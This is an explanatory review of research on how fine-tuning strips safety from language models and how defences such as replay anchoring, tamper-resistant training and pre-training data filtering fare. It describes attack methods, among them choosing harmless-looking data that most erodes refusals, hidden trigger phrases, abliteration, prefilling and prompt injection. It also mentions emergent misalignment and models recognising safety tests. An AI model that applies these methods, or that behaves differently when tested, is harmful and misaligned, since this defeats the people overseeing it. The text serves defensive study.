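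Some ordinary examples may do more harm than others because they resemble harmful ones. Luxi He and colleagues selected harmless examples that were close to harmful data in a model's activations, or in the weight changes they would cause, and found that training on them weakened safety. Other researchers have suggested that when new data is similar to the original safety data, training on it might overwrite what the model learned from the safety data.

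In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (May 2026), Wang and colleagues looked instead at where training moves a model's weights. They made one copy of a model harmful and another safer, and used the change in weights that produced each copy as a direction. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, most of its drift towards the harmful copy came early, while an automatic safety rating fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the rating fell to below 1. A safety check early in training could therefore be falsely reassuring.

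To test whether the drift explains the loss, the team scored every training example by the direction in which it would push the weights:

risk = Σ_m (u_m · h_m − u_m · s_m).

Here u_m is the direction in which the example would change part m of the model, h_m is the direction towards the harmful copy and s_m is the direction towards the safer one. The dot product of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. An example gets a high score if it pushes the model towards the harmful copy more than towards the safer one.

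The team then ranked the examples, took five groups of 1,000 from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and trained a separate model on each. With Dolly and one version of the harmful direction, the attack success rates were:

| Model | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
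| Llama 2 7B | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

The rate fell at every step in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and harmful direction tested. Ranking the examples by He and colleagues' measure of similarity in activations worked much worse. Across six combinations, the highest-risk group was on average less than one percentage point more harmful than the lowest-risk group, compared with about 50 points for the new score. This is evidence against the simplest version of the similarity account, although a newer similarity method that uses only safety-sensitive layers did well on some models.

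Having a reward model rate how safe each example looked was much simpler and worked nearly as well as the new drift score, with an average gap of 44 points between the extreme groups. Some of the most damaging examples in these "benign" datasets may therefore be visibly questionable, and a company could find them without measuring any weights. The drift score was better at ordering the groups in between. Scores the team computed on the 8-billion-weight Qwen model also ranked examples correctly for the 32-billion-weight version, so a company could screen its data on a small model before training a large one. The team acknowledges that an attacker could use the same scores to pick out the harmless-looking data that does the most damage.

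### Learning to answer what the model used to refuse

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team, proposes that an example's effect on safety depends on how the model would have responded to it before training. If the model would have refused a harmless request, training it to answer teaches it to help where it would otherwise refuse. It may then do the same with harmful requests.

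They tested this by training on harmless requests that a model tended to refuse anyway, paired with ordinary helpful answers. A content filter flagged none of the examples. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B's average harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5 was 2.82 after this training, compared with 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. In a follow-up, the team made four versions of the same 100 examples and kept the answers identical. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four versions. Its harmfulness after training rose in the same order, from 1.07 to 2.03.

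Training on requests that the model initially refused was not always enough to weaken its safety. In one comparison, the model refused 94% of one set of requests and 91% of another before training. The attack success rate was 5% after training on the first set and 69% after training on the second. The requests in the first set shared a simple surface cue, and the team thinks the model learned to ignore the cue without becoming less inclined to refuse in general. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a gap of 64 points is unlikely to be chance.

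This work counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, and in one test that rate reached 94% while average harmfulness was only 2.47. The account also doesn't explain some of the safety losses. Llama 3.1 8B initially refused only 2% of the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' method selected, yet its harmfulness rose to 1.59. The team also looked for a shared cause in the weights and found that its data and openly harmful data changed some weights in similar ways. This is weak evidence, because the similarities were small and the team had chosen the weights where its own data differed most from ordinary data.

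If the account is right, the companies most at risk are those whose normal business involves requests that a cautious model might refuse. A hospital's data may include questions about overdoses, and a security firm's may include questions about malware. Both have good reasons to train the model to answer, and a filter for harmful content would flag little of this data.

### Emergent misalignment

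In the experiments described so far, the training data contained little or nothing bad, and the model lost some of its refusals. Betley and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to write insecure code, and it then behaved badly in response to a range of unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to the summary in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, this kind of narrow training has produced broad misbehaviour in up to 50% of cases.

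Ordinary fine-tuning mostly weakens a model's refusals, whereas emergent misalignment spreads a bad behaviour beyond the task it was trained on. Later work also explains emergent misalignment differently, tracing it to internal features that correspond to a misaligned persona, which training on insecure code seems to strengthen. The same work found that benign fine-tuning can suppress these features, so ordinary data may repair this kind of damage even though it can weaken refusals. A refusal benchmark could miss emergent misalignment because it contains only harmful requests, and the bad behaviour can appear in answers to innocent ones.

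### The same procedure, different scores

Most of the results above come from one training run per condition. Fraser and colleagues examined how far such results can be trusted. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, repeating every run with five random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples. They saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. Including the copies trained on the models' own answers, this produced 150 fine-tuned models. They then measured the share of 440 harmful requests that each model fulfilled.

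In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. The two copies differed on the equivalent of about 40 requests, even though the data, settings and test were identical. Part of this difference came from the training and part from the test. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at the temperature the team used here, even a single copy got different scores across five tests. One copy scolded the user for a racist request in one test and wrote racist comments in another. Scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals, so fine-tuning both lowered safety and made it harder to measure.

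Other choices that a report might not mention also affected the results. A higher temperature raised the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on Mistral. Changing the number of passes through the data made some models worse and left others unchanged. The team also measured how offensive the answers to hate-speech requests were, and found that when two models had both "fulfilled" a request, one could have produced a harmless sentence and the other a string of insults.

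Both open-weight models are small. The paper describes them as instruction-tuned but links to base models, which may have had little safety training to lose. This makes the average loss of safety hard to interpret, but it matters less for the finding that identical procedures give different scores.

The team also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and its refusals improved. According to OpenAI's log, the company had checked the new model against its usage policies before releasing it to the customer, and the researchers suspect it had also added other safeguards. But the fine-tuned model also wrote some abusive text of a kind the researchers had not seen from the original. A model's refusal rate can therefore improve even if its answers are worse when it does comply.

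Qi and colleagues found that harmfulness rose for both models and every dataset, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. But chance could easily explain the difference of about four points between Alpaca and Dolly on Llama-2.

### An invented example with five runs

The following numbers are invented. A company measures the original model's safety score five times and gets 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90, an average of 0.90. It fine-tunes the model once, measures 0.86 and reports a loss of 0.04. It then repeats the fine-tuning with four more seeds:

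| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score after fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The average loss is 0.09, more than twice what the first run suggested. The standard deviation is 0.038 for the fine-tuned scores and 0.007 for the original ones, so the standard error of the loss is

√(0.038²/5 + 0.007²/5) ≈ 0.017.

With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.7 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from a loss of 0.04 to a loss of 0.14. The company can be fairly sure that fine-tuning lowered safety, but it can't be sure by how much.

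This interval describes the average result of the procedure. A single new copy can fall further from the average, and the same five scores give a range of roughly 0.69 to 0.93 for a sixth run. An assessor predicting how safe someone else's copy will be needs this wider range. Neither range accounts for judge errors or the choice of test requests.

### Relying on the original developer's score

Once a company adapts a model, the developer's safety score describes weights that the company no longer uses. The company needs to test both the original and the adapted model in its own set-up, with the same requests and the same judge. The test should include jailbreaks, because Llama 3's loss of safety after training on code appeared only when they were used. The company should also test the exact copy that it plans to release. Testing five other copies can show how reliable the training procedure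 is, but customers will use only the released copy. Any later retraining produces a new copy that needs its own test.

Repeated runs can be cheap for small models. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI about $38 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Dolly, so five runs would cost less than $200. A company that trains a large model on its own hardware may not be able to afford five runs. It can at least test the final copy several times, though this won't show how the next version will turn out.

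Qi and colleagues go further, arguing that a company building a tutoring app for schoolchildren must invest as much in safety as the original developer. Most small companies could not do that, but they can screen their data and test the resulting model. When Qi and colleagues wrote in 2023, it was unclear whether anyone would be liable if a company accidentally removed a model's safeguards and the model then caused harm.

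## Defences meant to survive fine-tuning

Besides screening its data and testing the result, a company that adapts a model can change the training so that the model learns the new task without losing its refusals. This works only if whoever runs the training wants to keep the refusals. If someone downloads a model to remove them, only protection built in before release can help. Researchers have tried both approaches and so far have had much better results when the defender controls the training.

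### Anchoring the model while it learns

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises one quantity, the model's error on the new examples. Alssum and colleagues borrowed objectives from continual learning, the study of how to teach a network new tasks without erasing old ones. Three of the six methods they tried add a penalty for moving away from the safety-trained model. In the method they rate best, called dark experience replay, the training minimises

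(average error on the new examples) + λ × (average of ‖f(x) − z‖² over saved safety examples).

The first term trains the model on the customer's task. The second is a penalty. To compute it, the provider saves some harmful requests before fine-tuning, along with z, the safety-trained model's raw scores for each possible next token. The penalty grows with the square of the gap between z and f(x), the current model's scores for the same request. λ sets the penalty's weight.

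The team tested this on the Llama 2 model they had safety-trained themselves, setting aside 250 safety examples for use with 5,000 examples of school maths. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 0.5% with the penalty and 66.0% without it. When a tenth of the customer's data was harmful, the rate was 2.3% instead of 76.7%, and at three-tenths it was 4.8% instead of 84.8%. The penalty slightly reduced accuracy on the harmless maths data, to 22.0% from 24.8%. It reduced helpfulness more. After training on the data that was a tenth harmful, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

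With the method that only keeps the model's activations close to their earlier values, the model refused just 3.0% of those harmless requests. But the attack success rate jumped from 2.7% when a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful to 55.6% when a fifth was, and a provider rarely knows how much of the data it receives is harmful.

The team also tried protecting individual weights, with the penalty

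Σ_i (λ/2) × F_i × (θ_i − θ_i,safe)²,

where θ_i is a weight, θ_i,safe is its value before fine-tuning and F_i estimates how much the model's safety depends on it. After maths training the attack success rate was still 44.8%, and after coding training the model solved 8.5% of test problems instead of 20.7%. This fits the earlier finding by Wei, Huang and colleagues that freezing the weights most important for safety barely helps.

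All of these penalties treat a harmless example in the same way as a harmful one. Goel and colleagues vary the penalty with the risk of the data being trained on. They minimise

α × (error on the examples) + β × (divergence from the original model),

where β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × s and α = 1 − β. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure again, and s is a risk estimate between 0 and 1. It comes either from a simple classifier that reads the model's activations before it answers, or from a judge model that rates the answers. Suppose β can range from 0.1 to 0.9. A harmless example with s = 0.05 gives β = 0.14, so the model mostly learns from it. A harmful one with s = 0.95 gives β = 0.86, and the model mostly stays where it was.

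On the five small models that had lost nearly all their safety to 300 harmful examples, this method held the attack success rate between 1.7% and 9.1%, compared with about 97% after ordinary fine-tuning. The adaptive part contributed less to this improvement than the paper implies, since a fixed penalty already held the rate between 4.3% and 14.0%. Adapting the penalty helped much more against a hidden trigger, the secret phrase that defeats an audit of the finished copy. When the phrase was present, ordinary fine-tuning gave a success rate above 90% on four of the five models. The fixed penalty reduced the rate to 21% to 46%, and the adaptive penalty reduced it to 4% to 18%.

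The method did less well against an attack that teaches the model an obedient persona instead of harmful answers. On the two Qwen models, the attack succeeded about 16% of the time, compared with 21% to 23% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method may be weaker here because such data contains little that the risk estimate can detect.

Alssum and colleagues assume a closed service, where customers supply the data and the developer chooses the training objective. Goel and colleagues are also concerned about people who fine-tune publicly available models, but anyone who downloads a model can leave the penalty out.

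### Training past the first words

To repair shallow alignment, Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then break off into a refusal. In their formula, this lowers the probability that the model completes a harmful answer once it has begun one. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, a jailbreak that always gets past the opening succeeds 10% of the time instead of 90%. Their model resisted jailbreaks much better, but harmful fine-tuning still undid its safety.

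Circuit breaking, which *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares with its own method, can in principle disrupt a harmful answer at any point, not just at the opening. It trains a small set of added weights to keep the model's activations on harmless text the same and to turn its activations on harmful text at right angles to their original direction, so that the model can no longer process harmful text properly.

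Circuit breaking resists jailbreaks well and has little effect on ordinary use. But Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that it did not survive fine-tuning. They put a circuit-broken Llama 3 8B through five fine-tuning attacks, and jailbreaks then succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary safety-trained version. O'Brien's team used circuit breaking to suppress knowledge of dangerous biology, and further training on Wikipedia text brought it back. Covering the whole answer therefore raises S_J, the score under jailbreaking, but there is little sign that it raises S_F, the score after fine-tuning.

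### Training against simulated attackers

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the safeguard itself hard to train away. Their method, tampering attack resistance or TAR, starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and attacks it over and over during training. Each round has an inner and an outer loop:

1. In the inner loop, the program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
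2. In the outer loop, it measures how far the attacked copy has recovered the unwanted ability and calculates a change of weights that would reduce the recovery. It applies this change to the original weights and discards the copy.

For dangerous knowledge, the team ran 750 rounds. The objective is to choose the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × (average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ).

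Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and L_TR is lower when the attacked copy is safer. L_retain, which protects general ability, combines the model's error on harmless text with the distance between its activations and those of the model before this training. An exact calculation would have to trace each original weight's effect through every step of the attack, which may not be feasible, so the team treats each attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

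The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When the objective was to maximise the attacker's error, the model learned to make that error very large for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Making the attacked copy's predictions as uncertain as possible worked better, and eventually held the simulated attacker back through the whole inner loop.

They tested Llama 3 8B on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. They ran 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each remaining subject, most for 500 steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. General knowledge was measured on other subjects.

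| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | Best rival method, average after attack | General knowledge without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cyber | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

The biology version lost more general knowledge than its 12.6-point drop suggests. Guessing also scores 25% on this test, so the model lost about 30% of its margin over guessing, which few developers would accept in a product.

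TAR did much less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, its average jailbreak success rate was 63.9% in the results table (61.7% in the text), compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. S_F was therefore about 0.36 with TAR and 0.28 without it, but TAR lowered the conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

These figures are averages over attacks, and an attacker will choose whichever one works. The team reports that TAR was less reliable against attacks that train only a small set of weights, and against some settings outside the range used in its training. They show that a developer can patch particular gaps, but the attacker acts after the developer and can look for another gap.

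### Running the same attacks again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, checked TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

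Qi's team kept the released model, code, data, settings and judge the same and changed only the order of the training examples, which they shuffled differently in each of five runs. At two of the original paper's attack settings, the most harmful run scored almost the same as the Llama 2 model without the defence. The team also reran three of the original attacks on TAR with five random seeds each, and chance variation was enough to make that defence fail too.

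Testing a defence with a single run of an attack can easily mislead. If the attack breaks the defence 30% of the time, a researcher who runs it once will probably report that the defence held. But an attacker needs only one copy of the model with the defence broken, and has a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of getting at least one in five runs.

Qi and colleagues also got very different results when they ran the same attack with different training software, slightly adjusted its settings or changed the format of the test prompts. The last change is troubling because it requires no better attack, so a model can appear to have lost dangerous knowledge that the test merely failed to draw out. The researchers want developers to make narrower claims and state exactly which attacks those claims cover. They compare this to a safe's TL-15 rating, which certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with common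 burglary tools for 15 minutes.

The claims for TAR became narrower. The version that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps and reported tests against 28 attacks. A later version claims resistance to hundreds of steps and reports tests against 26 attacks. It also cites the critique and acknowledges discussions with several of the critics. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the criticism had some influence.

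Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such defences may still make attacks harder in some cases and that better versions may follow. But in TamperBench, a later test by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), each of the five specially protected models became highly harmful under the most effective attack against it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the model from learning dangerous knowledge, whereas the defences described so far leave that knowledge in the weights and try to stop the model from using it. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered text. Their strict filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, or 8.4% of the main training text. A milder version used a classifier to restore harmless documents in the last, more specialised stage of training. Running the classifier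 took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard WMDP biology questions, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version and showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

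The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Training on Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, did not restore the knowledge, as expected if it is absent rather than suppressed.

However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts its cost at around $200. O'Brien and colleagues agree that a few thousand more steps would add very little to the cost. They expect the real obstacle to be getting good training data, since building the WMDP questions and the accompanying texts cost over $200,000. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the simulated attacker already had those texts.

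No one knows how the protection changes with model size, either. If the number of steps and tokens stayed the same, attacking a model ten times as large would cost roughly ten times as much, or about $2,000. But the forum post notes that there are no rigorous studies of whether larger models would need more steps or fewer.

The main weakness of filtering training data is that an attacker can put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. The researchers reply that someone who can find the right text can read it without the model's help. That is a fair answer if the attacker needs a single fact, but less so if they have the papers and can't understand them, which is where a capable model would help most.

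Circuit breaking covers some of this gap, because it made the models fail even when they were given the answer. The two defences together resisted a wider range of attacks than either did alone. But no model, with either defence or both, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the text.

Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. Other teams filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents that a developer can remove, whereas a willingness to comply with harmful requests can arise without specific facts. If so, filtering can't make refusals durable. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to go beyond filtering by teaching the model false biology, but this failed and often raised its score on the hazardous questions.

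These models were small and had no chat training, and the team stopped training them soon after the unfiltered version passed 50% on the standard biology questions. A frontier model might be able to infer some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology it keeps.

### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

A defence that survives fine-tuning could still fail against a simpler attack. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (2026) tests defences of this kind against abliteration, which removes the model's ability to refuse, and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. Neither attack needs training, yet they raised attack success rates from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. The paper concludes that current open-weight defences still achieve only shallow alignment.

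*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that a test covering only fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because people who run their own copy of a model can also manipulate its prompts or internal activations, which takes far fewer resources than retraining it.

### Which attacker each defence stops

| Defence | User who can only send prompts | Customer of a fine-tuning service | Person with the weights |
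|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring during fine-tuning | No effect | Large rise in S_F, even with some harmful data | No effect |
| Training past the first words | Rise in S_J | Little or no rise in S_F | Little or no rise in S_F |
| Training against simulated attackers | Not designed for this | May raise the cost of some attacks | May raise the cost of some attacks |
| Filtering the pre-training data | Helps if the user lacks the knowledge | Helps until the customer supplies the knowledge | Helps until the attacker supplies the knowledge |

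Anchoring has the largest measured effect. When a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Alssum and colleagues' maths model had an S_F of 0.98 with replay and 0.23 without it. An assessor can count this protection for a closed service if the developer confirms that it trains every customer's copy this way, but not for a model whose weights have leaked.

For an open-weight model, filtering has the best evidence. It raises the lowest safety score an attack can produce. As given earlier, this minimum is 1 − a, where a is the share of requests the model is able to answer harmfully. Suppose filtering cuts a from 0.60 to 0.15. An attack that removes every refusal but adds no knowledge can then lower the safety score only to 0.85, instead of 0.40. If the attacker has papers that let the model answer another 30 of every 100 requests, the minimum drops to 0.55.

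## The discount factor: lowering a safety score to allow for attacks

Attacking every new model takes time, money and skilled people, so an assessor often has only an ordinary safety score, S. As a shortcut, the assessor can multiply S by a discount factor, d, between 0 and 1 to allow for attacks. If S is 0.95 and d is 0.6, the adjusted score is 0.57.

The choice of d matters most in a risk index, a single number R that combines the safety score with a capability score C, the model's result on tests of abilities that people could misuse. A simple version is

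R = C × (1 − d × S).

In this illustrative formula, C is how much the model could help someone do serious harm, and 1 − dS is the share of harmful requests it would answer once people attack it. Because the formula multiplies the two, R is high only if both are high. A model that knows little chemistry poses little chemical risk even if it never refuses, and so does an expert model that refuses every harmful request even under attack.

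### How a discount can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A is very capable and well protected (C = 0.8, S = 0.95), and model B is less capable and less safe (C = 0.5, S = 0.7).

| d | R for model A | R for model B | Riskier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.15 | B |
| 0.8 | 0.192 | 0.22 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.344 | 0.29 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.572 | 0.395 | A |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |

If all the measured safety survives (d = 1), B looks nearly four times as risky as A. If only 60% of it survives, A is the riskier model. The order changes where the two formulas give the same value:

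0.8 − 0.76d = 0.5 − 0.35d, so d = 0.30 / 0.41 ≈ 0.73.

Two people may therefore agree on every test result but disagree about which model is more dangerous, only because one expects more than 73% of the measured safety to remain after an attack and the other expects less.

The discount also sets a minimum risk, because even a model with a perfect safety score has R = C(1 − d). For model A at d = 0.6, this minimum is 0.32, which is still above B's 0.29. More safety training could not bring A below B in this index, but reducing A's dangerous abilities could. At d = 0, the safety score has no effect and R equals C, which is the right setting for someone who believes that attackers will remove every refusal.

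Many comparisons don't depend on d. If one model is both more capable and less safe than another, it has the higher R at every value of d. The order can change only when the more capable model is also the safer one, as with A and B. Concordia AI's report for the third quarter of 2025 uses the term "Risk Pareto Frontier" for the set of models that no other model beats with both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. For every model off the frontier, at least one other model is riskier at every value of d, provided that d is the same for all of them. The arguments about d concern the order of the models on the frontier, which in that report were mostly reasoning models.

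### Deriving d from attack results

In the formula, dS takes the place of residual safety, so an assessor who has measured residual safety can work out the discount directly:

d = residual safety / S.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A's score falls from 0.95 to 0.70 under jailbreaking (S_J) and to 0.05 after malicious fine-tuning (S_F). If 80% of attackers use jailbreaks and 20% fine-tune the model, the average residual safety is

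0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.57,

and d is 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.6. Other mixes of attackers give very different values:

| Attackers who fine-tune | Residual safety | d | R for model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| All | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

R rises by about 0.05 for every 10 percentage point increase in the share of attackers who fine-tune. The mix of attackers is also the hardest part of the calculation to estimate. There are thousands of stripped models on public websites, for instance, but their number doesn't show how many people use them or what for.

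It is also unclear what the percentages should count. If they count people, someone who asks one idle question has the same weight as someone who works on a weapon for a year. If each of the 20% who fine-tune sends five times as many harmful requests as each jailbreaker, fine-tuners send 56% of the requests. Counting requests instead of people then lowers d from 0.60 to 0.36 and raises R from 0.34 to 0.53. An assessor who cares mainly about the most serious attempts would have to weight fine-tuners even more heavily.

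An average over attackers may be the wrong starting point for an open-weight model, because every attacker is free to choose the more effective attack. The share of attackers who could fine-tune it matters more than the share who have done so.

Losses measured in earlier experiments give some idea of the values d takes in practice. Each row shows the score after an attack or further training, divided by the score before it.

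| Model and treatment | S | Residual safety | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, least effective ready-made jailbreak | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1.05 |
| o4-mini, attack spread over a conversation | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, universal jailbreak in chemistry | 1.00 | 0.25 or less | 0.25 or less |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 0.945 | 0.682 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on ten harmful examples | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
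| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 300 harmful examples | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The tests and judges differ between rows, so readers can't use the table to rank the models. It does show that d depends on both the model and the attack. For o4-mini alone, d ranges from 0.07 to slightly above 1. A value above 1 would raise the safety score above the one measured without an attack, so an assessor would set d to 1 and treat the apparent improvement as noise or a quirk of the attack.

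A discount based on jailbreaking and fine-tuning also leaves out other attacks, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a developer's training data. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which these attacks took relatively few resources, regardless of the model's size.

The formula has a further weakness in that it keeps C fixed, although an attack can change what the model is able to do. Careless fine-tuning can ruin a model's general ability, while training on specialist text can add dangerous knowledge. A more careful version calculates the risk for each group of attackers and then takes the average:

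R = w_J × C_J × (1 − S_J) + w_F × C_F × (1 − S_F),

where w_J and w_F are the shares of jailbreakers and fine-tuners, and C_J and C_F are the model's capability after each kind of attack. With the 80/20 mix, a loss of a tenth of A's capability through fine-tuning (C_F = 0.72) lowers R from 0.344 to 0.329. If the attackers instead add knowledge and raise C_F to 0.90, R is 0.363. These corrections are small next to the effect of the mix, so the simple formula is good enough until someone has a firm estimate of who the attackers are.

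### Concordia AI's risk indices

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 leading developers and gives them separate risk indices for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. According to its report for the third quarter of 2025, the highest index recorded so far in each area had risen over the past year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

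Capability seems to have driven much of this. Reasoning models scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. In cyber offence, the best score rose within the year from 68.9 to 88.0 on a test of knowledge, and from 55.4 to 91.7 on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities. The GPT and Claude families still kept low indices in every domain, while the indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell in the three misuse domains.

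The low indices of the GPT and Claude families depend on how much credit their safety scores receive. Both families include some of the most capable models, so in the illustrative formula their risk would rise quickly as d fell, much as model A's does. The low indices would be justified if most attackers could use only the developer's service, but much less so if the weights leaked.

A discount for attacks makes less sense for loss of control, where the worry is that the model behaves badly without any outsider attacking it. A high score on the platform's honesty test, one of its tests in this area, could still be misleading, for example if the model recognises the test. But jailbreaking and fine-tuning results are little help in estimating how much to lower the score for this. An assessor who uses one d for all four domains would be applying a number based on misuse to a different problem.

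The severalfold rise that Concordia AI announced on August 12, 2026 is harder to interpret. The headline links it to multiple models crossing a "key threshold", but the platform's version 2.0 had launched only on July 19, so a new method could also have contributed.

Better models alone probably could not produce such a rise on the old tests. A score of 88 out of 100 can rise by only 14%. The best result on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, was 40 in the 2025 report, so it could at most have risen to two and a half times that. Falling safety could raise an index faster. In the illustrative formula without a discount, lowering model A's S from 0.95 to 0.85 triples R, from 0.04 to 0.12. But Concordia AI's headline for the first quarter of 2026 was that safeguards against misuse were improving, so falling safety is unlikely to explain the rise in the misuse indices.

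Harder capability tests with more room at the top could explain the rise, and so could a threshold built into the index. For example, an index might ignore all capability below a score of 60 and spread the remaining 40 points over a scale from 0 to 1. A model that improves from 65 to 75 would then go from 0.125 to 0.375, three times as high, even though its test score has risen by only 15%. Such a threshold could be sensible if abilities below it are of no use to an attacker. With a threshold like this, the models would really have improved, but the method would have magnified the improvement. Scoring the same older models with both versions of the platform would separate the two effects. If their indices jump too, the method is responsible for that part of the rise.

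Concordia AI also assesses individual models for payment. DeepSeek commissioned its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), for which Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on them. These terms address the most obvious conflict of interest, but an organisation that hopes for more commissions from the companies it ranks may still have some reason to rate them leniently. This is another reason to publish an index's formula and inputs, so that outsiders can recalculate it.

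### One discount for open and closed models

In Concordia AI's 2025 report, open-weight and proprietary models generally had similar capability and safety scores, although open-weight models scored notably lower in biology. If two models have the same capability score C and safety score S, applying the same discount factor d to both gives them the same R, even if anyone can strip the safeguards from one of them.

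Suppose an open-weight model and a closed model both have C = 0.6 and S = 0.85. The closed model faces only jailbreaks and keeps a residual safety of 0.70, so its R is 0.18. Attackers fine-tune the open-weight model, which lowers its residual safety to 0.05, so its R is 0.57. If the index uses d = 0.6 for both, each gets an R of 0.29. This overstates the closed model's risk by more than half and understates the open-weight model's by about half.

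Separate discounts for open and closed models would remove the largest error, but closed models also differ greatly. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI found that the cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among four leading closed models. Using a single d for all closed models would mean assuming that Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 lose the same share of their safety to an attacker.

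Gray Swan's tests also found large differences between models in their resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI system reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, attacks succeeded within 15 tries in 2.3% of cases for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Prompt injection is a different problem from users seeking harmful help, so these figures can't provide a value of d for misuse. But they make it harder to believe that models lose a similar share of their safety under attack.

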